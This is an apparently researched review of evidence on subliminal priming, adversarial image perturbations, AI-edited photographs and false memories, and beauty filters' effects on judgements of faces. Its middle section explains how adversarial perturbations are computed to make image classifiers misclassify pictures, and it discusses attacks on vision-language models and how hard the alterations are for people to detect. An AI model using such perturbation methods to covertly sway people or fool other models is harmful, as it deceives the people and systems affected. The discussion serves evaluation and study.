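In the 2000s several psychologists revived the idea in a more modest form, proposing that a hidden prime cannot create a desire but can strengthen or steer one that a person already has. For example, flashing the name of a drink brand might bring it to mind slightly more readily, which could affect what a person chooses to drink, but only if they were already thirsty.

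*Subliminal priming and persuasion* (Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, 2002) reports three studies testing whether subliminal primes can help persuade people. Primes related to thirst worked only on people who were already thirsty, affecting their behaviour and making a relevant advert more persuasive to them. In the third study, a prime related to sadness made an advert more persuasive when people expected to interact with someone else.

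In the two experiments of *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) flashed the brand name "Lipton Ice" during what participants took to be a visual detection task. Thirsty people exposed to the name chose that drink more often, and said they were more likely to order it, than thirsty people who were not. The prime made no such difference to people who weren't thirsty. One way the researchers made people thirsty was to give them salty food first. The awareness checks were a weak point. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, Muscarella, Brintazzoli and colleagues (2013) point out that this study and similar ones asked people what they had seen or had them identify the prime, and that critics think both methods underestimate awareness.

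Subliminal persuasion seemed to work with other needs as well. Bermeitinger and colleagues flashed the brand of a dextrose pill during a computer game, and participants then took more of those pills, but only if they were tired.

Bustin and colleagues studied a personality trait instead of a temporary need. They recruited 160 Americans online and analysed data from 140. Participants watched 30 rows of the letter Q and counted how many contained a small q. Before each row, the screen showed either "Red Bull" or the scrambled "Lde Ublr" for 33 milliseconds. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to order a Red Bull if they had to stay up late. The average rating was 3.41 after the brand name and 2.57 after the scrambled letters, a difference of about 0.38 standard deviations. The effect was larger in people who scored high on sensation seeking (an appetite for novelty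 and risk) and absent in those who scored low.

To check awareness, the researchers asked participants whether they had seen anything unusual, and then whether they had seen the words "Red Bull". They removed the seven who said they had. They did not use a forced-choice test, and they could not control exactly how long each person's computer displayed the words. They acknowledge that some participants may have been weakly conscious of the words. The study also measured stated intentions rather than purchases.

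The study is also too small to reliably detect a typical effect. Bustin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the average correlation between subliminal messages and people's choices was 0.06, equivalent to about 0.12 SD. If that is the true effect, a study with 70 people in each group would find a significant result only about one time in nine. Any significant result would also exaggerate the effect, because the observed difference would have to be at least 0.33 SD, nearly three times the true one.

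The condition about needs is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If a study finds nothing, the theory's defenders can say that the participants weren't thirsty enough or had the wrong personality. Veltkamp, Custers and Aarts (2010) also reported an effect without the need. After they subliminally paired the idea of drinking with positive words, people who were not thirsty drank more water. A warning can apparently block the effect of a brand prime, according to the British Psychological Society's summary of a 2013 study, so even if the effect is real, it may occur only under narrow conditions.

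### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

Huestegge's two experiments directly tested the thirst condition. In the first, 230 people were either more or less thirsty, and saw either a well-known drink brand or a comparable non-word. The results showed some signs of an effect. In the second, all 146 people were as thirsty as the procedure could make them, and the prime had no effect on their choices.

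This is the right way to follow up a suggestive result, but the published account is a conference abstract without effect sizes. If the 146 people were split into two equal groups, the second experiment had roughly a 63% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the Red Bull study, but only about an 11% chance of detecting one of 0.12 SD. Its result is therefore much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

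The evidence on subliminal anchoring is stronger. In anchoring, people's estimates move towards a number they have just considered, and the effect is one of the most robust findings in the psychology of judgement. Two earlier papers had reported that anchoring also works with numbers people cannot see, but under contradictory conditions. In one, participants took their time, while in the other the effect appeared only when they hurried.

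Röseler, Schütz and colleagues repeated both in *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, with preregistered methods and much larger samples. In their first study, 165 people estimated the price of a middle-class car after either €10,000 or €40,000 had flashed on the screen ten times, for 33 milliseconds each. People shown the higher number gave lower estimates on average, about €19,400 against €24,400, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. In the original study, the higher number had raised estimates by 0.69 standard deviations.

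Participants in this study later identified 5.73 of 10 flashed numbers on average, significantly better than guessing, so the anchors were not subliminal for everyone. Röseler and colleagues cut the exposure to 17 milliseconds in their second study, in which 170 people estimated the chance that a lung disease would return to India within a year. Among those under time pressure, the effect was 0.10 SD and not significant, compared with 0.87 SD in the original study. The 95% confidence interval for both studies combined was −0.21 to 0.22 SD, which rules out effects as large as those first reported but not very small ones. Because of the pandemic, the researchers also had to move part of the second study online, where they could not check the display times.

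In another well-known experiment, Rydell and colleagues reported in 2006 that people's stated opinions of a man followed what they had read about his behaviour, while an indirect measure, based on response speed, followed positive or negative words flashed alongside his picture. Heycke and colleagues later ran two registered replications, in which the methods are reviewed and fixed before data collection. The indirect measure did not follow the flashed words in either replication.

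"Drink Coke" is an instruction, and *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules* (Tal and Mudrik, 2024) examined whether people can follow an instruction they don't see. An experiment from 2012 flashed the word "add" and then a pair of digits, such as 2 and 3, too briefly for people to perceive either. Participants seemed to respond faster to a visible 5 afterwards, as though they had done the sum. Other hidden instructions did not have this effect. Tal and Mudrik tripled the number of trials, adjusted the display to each person's threshold and tested whether people could see the instruction as well as the digits. Neither this experiment nor a second one, closer to the original procedure, found an effect.

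Tal and Mudrik tested 269 people in the first experiment and kept only 126, partly because 74 could see the hidden material better than chance. Excluding that many people risks regression to the mean, which can create false evidence of unconscious effects, but it can't explain why they found no effect. If people cannot follow an unseen instruction to add two digits, it seems unlikely that an unseen message could make a cinema audience go out and buy popcorn.

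### The Pokémon dispute

The longest argument is about Olson and Fazio's "surveillance task", an experiment published in 2001 in which nothing was hidden. It used evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because it repeatedly appears with pleasant or unpleasant things, as when advertisers put a new product next to puppies. Olson and Fazio claimed that the method worked on people who had not noticed the pairing, and other researchers have cited their paper more than 700 times.

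In *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021) reported a replication across 12 laboratories with 1,478 participants. Participants watched a stream of pictures and words and pressed a key whenever a target appeared. Among the items they could ignore, one unfamiliar Pokémon character always appeared next to something positive, such as the word "terrific", and another next to something negative. Each character appeared in 20 such pairings, each shown for 1.5 seconds. Later, in a series of trials, participants chose which of two images they preferred. A score above zero meant that they preferred the character paired with positive items.

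The awareness questions came last. Under Olson and Fazio's rule, people counted as aware only if they correctly described both pairings when asked open questions, such as whether they had noticed "anything out of the ordinary". Someone who remembered only that one character kept appearing with nice words counted as unaware. Moran and colleagues therefore added three other rules. Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) added a fifth in their reanalysis, *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, which excluded anyone classed as aware under any of the first four.

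| Who counted as aware | Share of participants | Average preference among everyone else, in SD (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| People who correctly described both pairings (Olson and Fazio's rule) | 8% | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) |
| People who mentioned any systematic pairing | 31% | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) |
| People who, when told that the pairings might have occurred, said that they had | 48% | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) |
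| People who said so and also identified which character was which | 27% | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) |
| People classed as aware by any of these rules | 54% | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.10) |

Only the original rule produced a significant effect. In a reply published with the replication, Olson and Fazio called the result an "unqualified replication". They pointed out that the replication's four estimates did not differ significantly from each other, and that under their own rule the effect went in the predicted direction in 11 of 12 samples. They also argued that stricter rules can exclude people who were unaware. Someone who has come to like a character without knowing why may correctly guess that it appeared with pleasant things.

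Kurdi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the replication, reply that comparing the four estimates is misleading because they come from largely the same people. They instead used the first two rules to divide participants into separate groups. The effect was 0.31 SD among the 110 who had described both pairings, 0.36 among the 333 who had noticed something but not given a full description, and 0.05, not significantly different from zero, among the remaining 1,007. Olson and Fazio's "unaware" group combined the last two groups. The weighted average of those two effects is about 0.13, almost exactly the effect in the replication, and roughly 70% of it comes from the 333 partly aware participants.

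That is a convincing explanation of the original finding. Olson and Fazio's point about guessing is a fair criticism of the rules under which people pick a character or say whether a described pairing occurred. It is less persuasive against the second rule, under which people count as aware only if they mention a pairing in their own words.

The reanalysis does not prove that the effect is zero. Under their strictest rule, Kurdi and colleagues calculated that the data favoured no effect by about 23 to 1, using a standard assumption about how large an effect might be. When they assumed that any effect would be small, the ratio fell to 1.6 to 1, which is inconclusive. The awareness measures were also poor. Nearly half of participants were counted inconsistently, as aware under a rule that identified few people as aware but as unaware under one that identified many. The awareness questions came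 at the end, so the answers depended on memory.

Earlier research on the task also gave little reason for confidence. Moran and colleagues found an average effect of 0.20 SD across 23 published studies. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the effect fell to 0.07 SD and was no longer significant. Detecting even the 0.12 SD effect reliably would take about 550 people. Kurdi and colleagues add that experiments have largely failed to change attitudes when they showed the pairings too briefly, or too far from the centre of vision, for people to consciously register them.

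### What survives

Subliminal stimuli do affect people in some ways. The University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) reports that Greenwald, who had also tested the self-help tapes, found that a hidden word could reliably affect responses to a visible one, but only if the visible word followed within a tenth of a second and people responded quickly. He described unconscious thought as fast but fairly unintelligent.

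Muscarella and colleagues found effects that lasted somewhat longer. They showed 24 people familiar brand logos for 17 milliseconds each, near the threshold of awareness, and then asked them whether a string of letters was a word. People recognised a brand name 55 milliseconds faster when its logo came just before it, and still about 25 milliseconds faster after a gap of five seconds. For associated words, such as "hamburger" after the McDonald's logo, people were 21 milliseconds faster at the shortest gap, with no reliable advantage at longer ones. Seeing a logo can evidently make the brand's name easier to read, but reading a name faster doesn't necessarily mean liking the brand more.

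Simple judgements can shift as well. Elgendi and colleagues describe experiments in which a hidden smiling or scowling face changed how much people liked a Chinese character shown straight afterwards. *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words* (2018) reports that people drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, especially if they were thirsty. Their mood and ratings of the drinks did not change significantly, so the faces seem to have affected how much they drank without changing their opinion of the drink.

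Lasting changes in preference are much harder to find. Muscarella and colleagues cite one experiment in which people came to prefer hidden symbols that had earned them money over those that had lost it. But *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception* (Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, 2025) concludes that even habitual responses depend on consciously perceiving the stimulus. On the best reading of current evidence, unseen stimuli can affect quick responses and some immediate judgements, but nobody has reliably shown that they cause lasting changes in what people like or buy. Very small effects remain possible.

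### Why visible alterations are a different case

A retouched portrait could still influence voters despite this evidence. Subliminal stimuli are weak because experimenters have to make them too brief or faint to perceive, whereas someone viewing a retouched portrait can look at the smoother skin for as long as they like. Voters can also judge the candidate while looking at the portrait, so timing matters less than it does for a flashed word, which has to influence a decision before its effect fades.

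In anchoring experiments, a number that people see and consider has a large effect on their estimates, while the same kind of number flashed for a few hundredths of a second had no detectable effect. But visibility may not be enough. Röseler and colleagues note that researchers have also failed to replicate experiments in which the number was in plain view but irrelevant, such as the number on a football player's jersey when people estimated how well he would play. People may need to use the information, not just see it. A voter judging a candidate's trustworthiness from a portrait is using the face, so altering the face is more likely to affect the judgement than altering the wallpaper.

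The Pokémon experiment is the closest of these studies to AI influence, because participants could see everything and the question was whether they noticed a pattern. Its results are a reason to doubt that repeatedly showing a candidate beside pleasant images would win over people who never notice the pairing. They are less relevant to retouching. The Pokémon participants had to connect a character with the words and pictures shown beside it over several minutes, while looking for something else. A voter judging a retouched portrait has no such connection to learn, because the change is part of the face.

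## Can unnoticed changes to an image alter what people see or remember?

Adversarial perturbations are faint changes to a picture that make image-recognition software misclassify it. They affect people too, but only weakly when the change is hard to see. Editing what a photograph shows, for example by adding a military vehicle, seems to have a much larger effect on what people remember.

### How software computes a perturbation

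A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers from 0 to 255 that give the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers. An image classifier, usually a neural network, turns this list into a probability for each thing the picture might show.

Suppose the picture shows a vase and someone wants the network to classify it as a cat. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used a standard method that repeats three steps:

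1. For every number in the picture, calculate whether raising it slightly would make "cat" more or less probable.
2. Move every number by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes "cat" more probable.
3. If any number is now more than ε levels from its original value, bring it back to that limit.

In symbols, if X is the original picture and Xᵢ is the picture after i rounds, then

Xᵢ = clip(Xᵢ₋₁ + α × sign(∇ log P(cat)), X − ε, X + ε)

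Here α is the size of each move, and ∇ log P(cat) is the gradient, which contains the answers from step 1. "Sign" keeps only the direction of each answer, and "clip" carries out step 3. If ε is 2, a red value that starts at 120 must end up between 118 and 122.

Changing any one number by two levels has little effect on the network. But the method changes nearly 200,000 numbers at once, each in the direction that favours "cat", so the small effects add up. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

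Researchers compute the perturbation against several neural networks at once because they cannot calculate a gradient for a human brain. They hope that a pattern that misleads all of the networks will also affect people.

### Brief glimpses

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a mask of high-contrast patterns. People then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Some photographs had a perturbation meant to push the choice towards the wrong answer. Others had the same perturbation flipped upside down, which kept the amount of noise the same but no longer lined it up with the picture. The flipped version changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

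People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues republished the data and gave a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. Since a perturbation could cause mistakes just by hiding parts of the cat, the original researchers also used pictures for which both answers were wrong. For example, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted answer more than half the time.

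Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made these alterations large enough to notice, with ε set at 32 or 40. Other early experiments also used conspicuous images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could predict how a machine would label pictures designed to fool it, including some that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that people were making educated guesses from superficial features, such as colour, and from the few answers on offer. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement between people and machines fell to near chance.

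### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced ε to between 2 and 16 levels. People saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions plainly showed the same thing, so people could not choose just by identifying it. The researchers ran three such experiments, each with about 390 people.

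One experiment used photographs that actually showed a cat (or another target). Each photograph had two versions, one perturbed so that the networks rated it as more cat-like and the other so that they rated it as less cat-like. People chose the version with the higher rating about 54% of the time. This could be merely because one perturbation sharpened the picture and the other blurred it.

Another experiment used photographs of things other than cats. It compared a version of each photograph perturbed towards "cat" with a version that used the mirror image of that perturbation, which contains the same amount of noise. People chose the targeted version about 56% of the time. The targeted versions looked more distorted, but a control experiment indicated that this was not why people chose them.

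The most convincing experiment perturbed one copy of a photograph towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People had to pick the more cat-like copy in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like copy in others. They again agreed with the networks about 56% of the time. Someone who just preferred the sharper or cleaner copy would have chosen the same one for both questions.

The bias grew with the size of the perturbation. With a perturbation of two levels, people in the cat-and-truck experiment made the predicted choice only 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that the researchers had not used to make the images. For a choice between two pictures, 52% corresponds to a d′ of 0.07. An evaluator would need roughly 4,900 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small bias, which is why the experiments needed hundreds of people.

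The researchers also checked that a few unusual pictures did not cause the result, and found no sign that people were more sensitive to the more conspicuous perturbations. When asked what a single picture showed, people made few errors even at 16 levels.

There is less evidence about what people noticed. Two of the researchers, Elsayed and Mozer (2024), write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. This evidence is informal and more convincing for the smallest perturbations than for those at 16 levels, which Elsayed and Mozer describe as "more obviously manipulated".

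### Why a forced choice finds what people would not report

A viewer asked whether an omelette reminds her of a cat will say no, because any impression of a cat is far too faint to mention. But if she has to choose which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, even a very faint impression can sway a choice she would otherwise make at random.

We would expect the 52% result if the perturbation decided four of every 100 choices and the other 96 were random. The viewer could not tell which four, and each of them would feel like a guess. A researcher can detect the bias only by adding up thousands of choices.

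Forced choice is a very sensitive method because it removes every other reason for choosing, but this also makes the result easy to overstate. A voter choosing between candidates has many other reasons, including party, policies and what friends think, so an influence that can shift a forced choice may have almost no effect on a vote. Voters also see only one version of a portrait, without a second copy to compare it with.

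The cat experiments show that perturbations can make an image look slightly more like a cat, which is evidence about perception rather than persuasion. Veerabadran and colleagues say it is still an open question whether perturbations can alter impressions such as how trustworthy someone seems. An evaluator could test this by training a network to predict people's trust ratings, computing perturbations that raise its predictions, and showing each person only one version of a portrait.

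The researchers are nevertheless concerned because software can make these images automatically, and an effect that is weak in individuals could be reliable across a population. The concern is reasonable, but a larger audience does not strengthen the effect on each person, and nobody has shown that these images can shift votes.

### Perturbations from more robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much stronger effects. They computed perturbations using adversarially trained networks, which are trained to classify perturbed images correctly. These networks are harder to fool, and the changes that do fool them tend to look more meaningful to people.

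The researchers recruited 119 people, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine categories, such as dog, frog and crab. With the largest perturbations in the range they focused on, about 90% of answers didn't match the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

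These perturbations were larger than those in the omelette experiments. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each number. They scaled the numbers to run from 0 to 1, then required the square root of the sum of the squared changes to be no more than 30. Two typical photographs in their dataset are about 130 apart on this measure, so 30 is fairly small. But this limit still allows a typical (root-mean-square) change of about 20 levels out of 255, and much larger changes in some places. People can easily recognise a picture through random noise of this size, though they may still see the noise.

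It is also unclear whether people misperceived these pictures. A perturbation that adds faint frog-like features to a photograph of a dog has, to some extent, put a frog in the picture. *L-WISE* (2024) used related perturbations to help people learn image categories, and in one example something like an extra antelope appeared in the foreground. A viewer who reports an antelope there is describing what is now in the picture. Gaziv and colleagues did not test whether people noticed that the pictures had changed, so their experiment shows that the changes strongly influenced perception, but not that the influence went unnoticed.

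*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) used subtle image changes to steer chosen neural activity in the visual cortex of macaques. The result may help explain the effects on people, but it does not show that anyone's judgement changed.

### Testing whether a change is imperceptible

A small ε doesn't guarantee that people won't see a perturbation, though computer scientists often treat it as if it does. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which 330 people saw examples and then judged whether photographs of birds had been perturbed. They did poorly when ε was 1 or 2, but spotted most perturbations at 4 and over 80% at 8. So people looking for the larger perturbations in the omelette experiments might well have found them.

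Different methods use the limit differently, so the limit alone does not determine whether people notice a change. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested perturbations designed to mislead AI models that process both images and text. At 8 levels, people identified 27.4% of the altered images, a far smaller share than in the bird survey.

The same paper compared four methods at 16 levels, and people flagged between about 30% and 84% of the images, depending on the method. These figures are useful only for ranking the methods. The ten participants were told that exactly half of 40 images were perturbed and had to pick the 20 most perturbed. All 40 were perturbed, so the average had to be 50% however visible the perturbations were.

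Some methods don't limit the size of the change but try to make it look natural, for example by recolouring a wall. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) created *SCOOTER*, a procedure for testing such methods on people, and applied it to six methods. The 346 participants first had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they understood the task. Each then rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

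The researchers used an equivalence test because a non-significant difference between the ratings would not prove that people couldn't tell the images apart. The test requires evidence that the difference is small enough to ignore. They set the limit at 0.2 points in either direction, based on how much the average rating of real images varied between samples.

| Method | Main change to the image | Average rating of altered images | Average rating of real images | Altered images that GPT-4o detected |
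|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Shifts the colours | −1.06 | 0.92 | 89% |
| cAdv | Adds patches of colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolours objects and background | −1.69 | 1.03 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | Alters edges in the background | −1.39 | 1.00 | 89% |
| AdvPP | Sharpens edges and deforms the background | −0.52 | 0.59 | 29% |
| ACA | Generates a new, similar image | −1.16 | 0.72 | 61% |

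All six methods failed. Even for AdvPP, the hardest to spot, the gap between real and altered images was 1.1 points, more than five times the limit. AdvPP also made people less confident that the real images were real.

Fazlija and colleagues also tried replacing the human judges with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well behind the best. Rating nearly 3,000 images cost about $5, compared with about $293 for a human study. GPT-4o correctly accepted 96% of real images and caught most of the obvious alterations, but it missed 71% of the AdvPP images. On average it rated those as more likely real than modified, whereas people rated them as more likely modified. A newer model might do better, but an evaluator would still have to check its ratings against people's.

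Standard automatic measures of image quality did worse still. They ranked Natural Color Fool best overall, although people found its changes the most obvious.

The study probably overstates how visible these alterations would be in everyday life, because participants knew they were looking for modified images. The alterations also targeted an unusually robust network, which may have required larger changes than an ordinary one. The results still refute the claim that the alterations are imperceptible.

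### Edited photographs and false memories

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested whether larger edits to a photograph can change people's memory of the original. They gave 200 Americans two minutes to look through 24 photographs, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. Each of four randomly assigned groups of 50 then saw a different second set of pictures.

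One group saw the original photographs again, and another saw a set in which AI had edited 12 of the 24. The edits included changing a woman's expression, removing signs of melting ice and adding a military vehicle. The other two groups saw five-second AI-generated videos, made from either the original or the edited photographs. Finally, everyone looked at a copy of each picture with the relevant detail covered and answered a question about the original, such as whether the bride had been smiling. People could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and the researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory.

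| What people saw the second time | Average false memories, out of 12 | Average confidence in them, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 2.27 | 4.54 |
| Videos of the original photographs | 2.84 | 4.38 |
| Edited photographs | 3.77 | 5.03 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 4.64 | 5.41 |

Edited photographs added about 1.5 false memories out of a possible 12, an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations (SD). Videos of edited photographs added about 2.4, or 1.2 SD. Both effects were statistically significant, but the effect of animating the originals was not. Only the videos of edited photographs made people significantly more confident in their false memories than the originals did. The four groups did equally well on the 12 photographs that the researchers left unedited, so they probably had similarly good memories to begin with.

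These effects are large, but "false memory" may be too strong a term for some answers. People first saw each photograph for only about five seconds, so some may never have noticed the bride's expression. They might then have relied on the more recent picture, either because they mistook it for the original or as a reasonable guess. At least one of the published example questions asked about "the picture" without saying which version, so some people may have correctly described the edited one. The test came soon after the second viewing, so the experiment does not show how long the errors would last.

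The study reports no test of whether participants noticed the individual edits. They knew that something might have changed, because the instructions said they would see "filtered" versions and the second set carried the label "AI-enhanced image", but nobody told them what the edits were. Pataranutaporn and colleagues point out that false memories increased despite the labels, but every group saw the label, so the experiment cannot show whether it reduced false memories.

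An evaluator could fill this gap by asking people, after the memory questions, whether and how each picture had changed between the two viewings. Their answers about the 12 unedited photographs would show how often people report changes that never happened. The question could also separate people who missed the bride's new smile from those who saw it appear and later remembered it as part of the original.

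## How much do filters and retouching change judgements of a face?

Beauty filters are a common edit, and they can change what people infer about someone's character. In experiments, the same person looked more intelligent and sociable with a filter, and also more trustworthy, though less consistently. There is much less evidence that filters change what people do, and most of the experiments did not properly check whether anyone noticed the filter.

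### The attractiveness halo effect

Research on the halo effect of good looks owes much to *What is beautiful is good* (Dion, Berscheid and Walster, 1972). The study tested whether people assume that attractive strangers have more desirable personalities and will lead better lives, for example as more competent husbands and wives. Students judged other students from photographs. According to Feingold (1992), they credited the attractive students with desirable traits more often.

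Later reviews confirmed the effect but found that it varies by trait. In a 1991 meta-analysis, Eagly and colleagues found a moderate average effect, which was largest for social competence, smaller for intellectual competence and close to zero for integrity and concern for others. This suggests that a better-looking portrait would make a candidate seem more sociable but not much more honest.

Most of the older experiments compared photographs of different people. An attractive student might also have had a better haircut, a friendlier expression or healthier skin than an unattractive one, and any of these could have improved the ratings. She might actually have been more intelligent, in which case the raters would have been partly right.

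### Do good looks raise earnings?

Earnings are a more demanding test of the effect of looks than ratings of a stranger's intelligence, because employers and customers are spending real money. *Beauty and Professional Success* (Bortnikova, Havranek and Irsova, 2024) collected 1,159 estimates from 67 studies of how looks relate to earnings or productivity outside the laboratory. On average, people one standard deviation (SD) more attractive than others earned or produced 4.3% more.

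Publication bias inflates that figure. A researcher who finds that beauty lowers pay may reasonably suspect a mistake and try another analysis, but a surprisingly large benefit is less obviously wrong. The bias is detectable because a study with noisy data needs a large estimate to reach significance. If researchers mostly publish significant results, the noisiest studies will report the largest effects. Conservative corrections for this pattern reduced the average to about 2.9%, and other methods reduced it further.

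In studies that also took account of cognitive ability, the remaining benefit of beauty to pay was close to zero, except for sex workers. Bortnikova and colleagues conclude that beauty is mostly a proxy for ability. That is hard to reconcile with Feingold's review, which found only trivial links between attractiveness and measured mental ability. Adjusting for test scores could also hide part of beauty's effect if teachers favour good-looking children, because beauty might then improve scores as well as pay.

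If the earnings gap reflects ability, even the corrected 2.9% would overstate how much a filter could raise someone's pay, because a filter can't improve ability. The ratings research may also have publication bias. Bortnikova and colleagues point out that earlier meta-analyses on beauty, which mostly covered laboratory experiments, did not correct for it.

### The same face with and without a filter

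Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, compared photographs of the same people with and without a beauty filter. They took 462 photographs of people with neutral expressions from two research databases, with equal numbers of men and women, a wide range of ages and several ethnic groups. They then applied the beauty filter from a selfie app that has had more than 500 million downloads. The filter changed the skin tone, eyes, eyelashes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips.

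The researchers recruited 2,748 people, mostly white and living in Britain or the United States, and told them to go with their gut feeling. Each person rated ten faces on scales from 1 to 7. Five of the faces had the filter, but the researchers didn't mention it, and nobody saw the same person twice. Each picture received about 30 ratings. The researchers then compared each original's median rating with that of its filtered version.

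Hair, clothing, expression and the person's actual intelligence were the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a difference in ratings. But the filter also made people look almost six years younger on average, and middle-aged people about 11 years younger, so the comparison does not separate the effect of attractiveness from that of apparent age. It does measure the effect of this filter, which is what an evaluator of filters needs.

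The filter raised the median attractiveness rating for 96.1% of the faces and lowered it for none. Ratings of intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness also rose significantly overall, though not for every face. The published test results put a limit on how many rose. The researchers used a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the faces by how much their ratings changed and adds up the ranks of those that went up. A given total is only possible if the number of increases is below a certain limit:

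| Trait | Most faces whose median rating can have risen, out of 462 |
|---|---|
| Sociability | 337 (73%) |
| Happiness | 330 (71%) |
| Intelligence | 241 (52%) |
| Trustworthiness | 174 (38%) |

The median trustworthiness rating did not rise for most people, though the filter may have slightly improved the ratings of their faces, since a median on a seven-point scale can miss small shifts. This fits the 1991 meta-analysis, in which looks affected judgements of social competence much more than judgements of integrity.

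#### Differences between men and women

Raters found the women more attractive than the men, with or without the filter, and the filter increased women's attractiveness ratings more than men's. Raters nevertheless rated the men as more intelligent, and the filter widened that gap by 331% among male raters and 159% among female raters. With the filter, women's lead in trustworthiness almost disappeared among male raters.

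Gulati and Oliver, two of the researchers, warn in a summary of the study that filters can worsen gender stereotypes. However, the intelligence result comes from a statistical model that adjusts for how attractive each face looked. When the researchers compared the pictures' median ratings directly, they found no clear difference between the intelligence ratings of men and women, before or after filtering. The large percentages therefore describe changes in a fairly small gap.

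#### Why the halo weakened

To measure the halo effect, the researchers fitted a line to the ratings:

trait rating = β₀ + β₁ × attractiveness rating + error

The slope, β₁, is how many points the trait rating rises for each extra point of attractiveness. It was positive for all four traits in both sets of photographs, but for intelligence and trustworthiness it was smaller after filtering.

The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning that extra attractiveness makes less difference above a certain level. The filter moved most faces towards that level and helped the least attractive most. Saturation might also explain why, in an earlier study of two *Cosmopolitan* models, professional make-up made them more attractive but did not change how intelligent they seemed. The models may already have been near the level where extra attractiveness stops helping.

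Gulati and colleagues suggest that filters could reduce the halo effect. This is plausible if everyone uses a filter. If only one of two job applicants does, the filter gives that applicant an advantage unrelated to the job.

#### Whether anyone noticed

The study shows how an undisclosed filter changes first impressions, but it did not test whether raters noticed the filter. Raters judged how unusual each person looked, meaning how much the person would stand out in a crowd, and reported how often they used filters themselves. They were not asked whether any photograph looked edited. Some may well have suspected editing, since half the faces each rater saw had the same filter, which was strong enough to make some of them look a decade younger.

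The raters also knew nothing else about these people and had no decision to make. An employer with a CV and an interview would have much better evidence of an applicant's intelligence.

### Do stronger filters have larger effects?

A stronger filter might improve ratings more, or it might look fake and put people off. *New study reveals how photo filters influence likability on dating apps* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment by Olivera-La Rosa, Chuquichambi and Ingram that compared two filter strengths. They asked 218 people at a Colombian university to judge 24 faces on a simulated dating app. Each face had an unfiltered version, a subtle version with changes such as smoother skin, and an exaggerated version with changes such as much larger eyes.

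Subtle filters generally made people like a face more, while exaggerated ones made no difference to liking. Neither strength significantly affected trust, although the researchers had expected exaggerated filters to reduce both liking and trust.

The experiment can't show that filters work only when people don't notice them, because participants saw the same faces in different versions and could have spotted even the subtle changes by comparing them. Exaggerated filters might also fail simply because very large eyes are not especially attractive, whether or not people realise that software enlarged them.

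Other dating studies give conflicting results on trust. Appel, Hutmacher and colleagues, in *Using beauty filters in male Tinder profiles reduces women's evaluations of trustworthiness*, found that filters made men more attractive to women and increased women's interest in dating them, but made the men seem less trustworthy. The researchers edited photographs of ten men with FaceApp, according to PsyPost's *Beauty filters boost men's attractiveness but dent their trustworthiness*. In another dating-site study, which one of its researchers discussed with PsyPost, women found a man more trustworthy in an enhanced picture, while men found a woman less trustworthy in one. With so few faces, the results may depend heavily on which people and edits the researchers chose.

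### Filters in a request for money

Herring, Yang and Dainas (2024), in *The Filtered Appeal*, studied something closer to a consequential decision. They analysed responses from 860 people who watched a one-minute video in which an art student asked for donations to replace a broken laptop. A man or a woman played the student, and each actor appeared in three versions, meant to be low, medium and high in attractiveness. Each participant saw one of the six videos, then rated the student and said how much they would give.

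The filters hardly changed how attractive the actors seemed. The woman's three versions averaged 4.01, 3.97 and 4.10 out of 7, and the differences between the man's versions were not significant either. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether greater attractiveness brings in more money.

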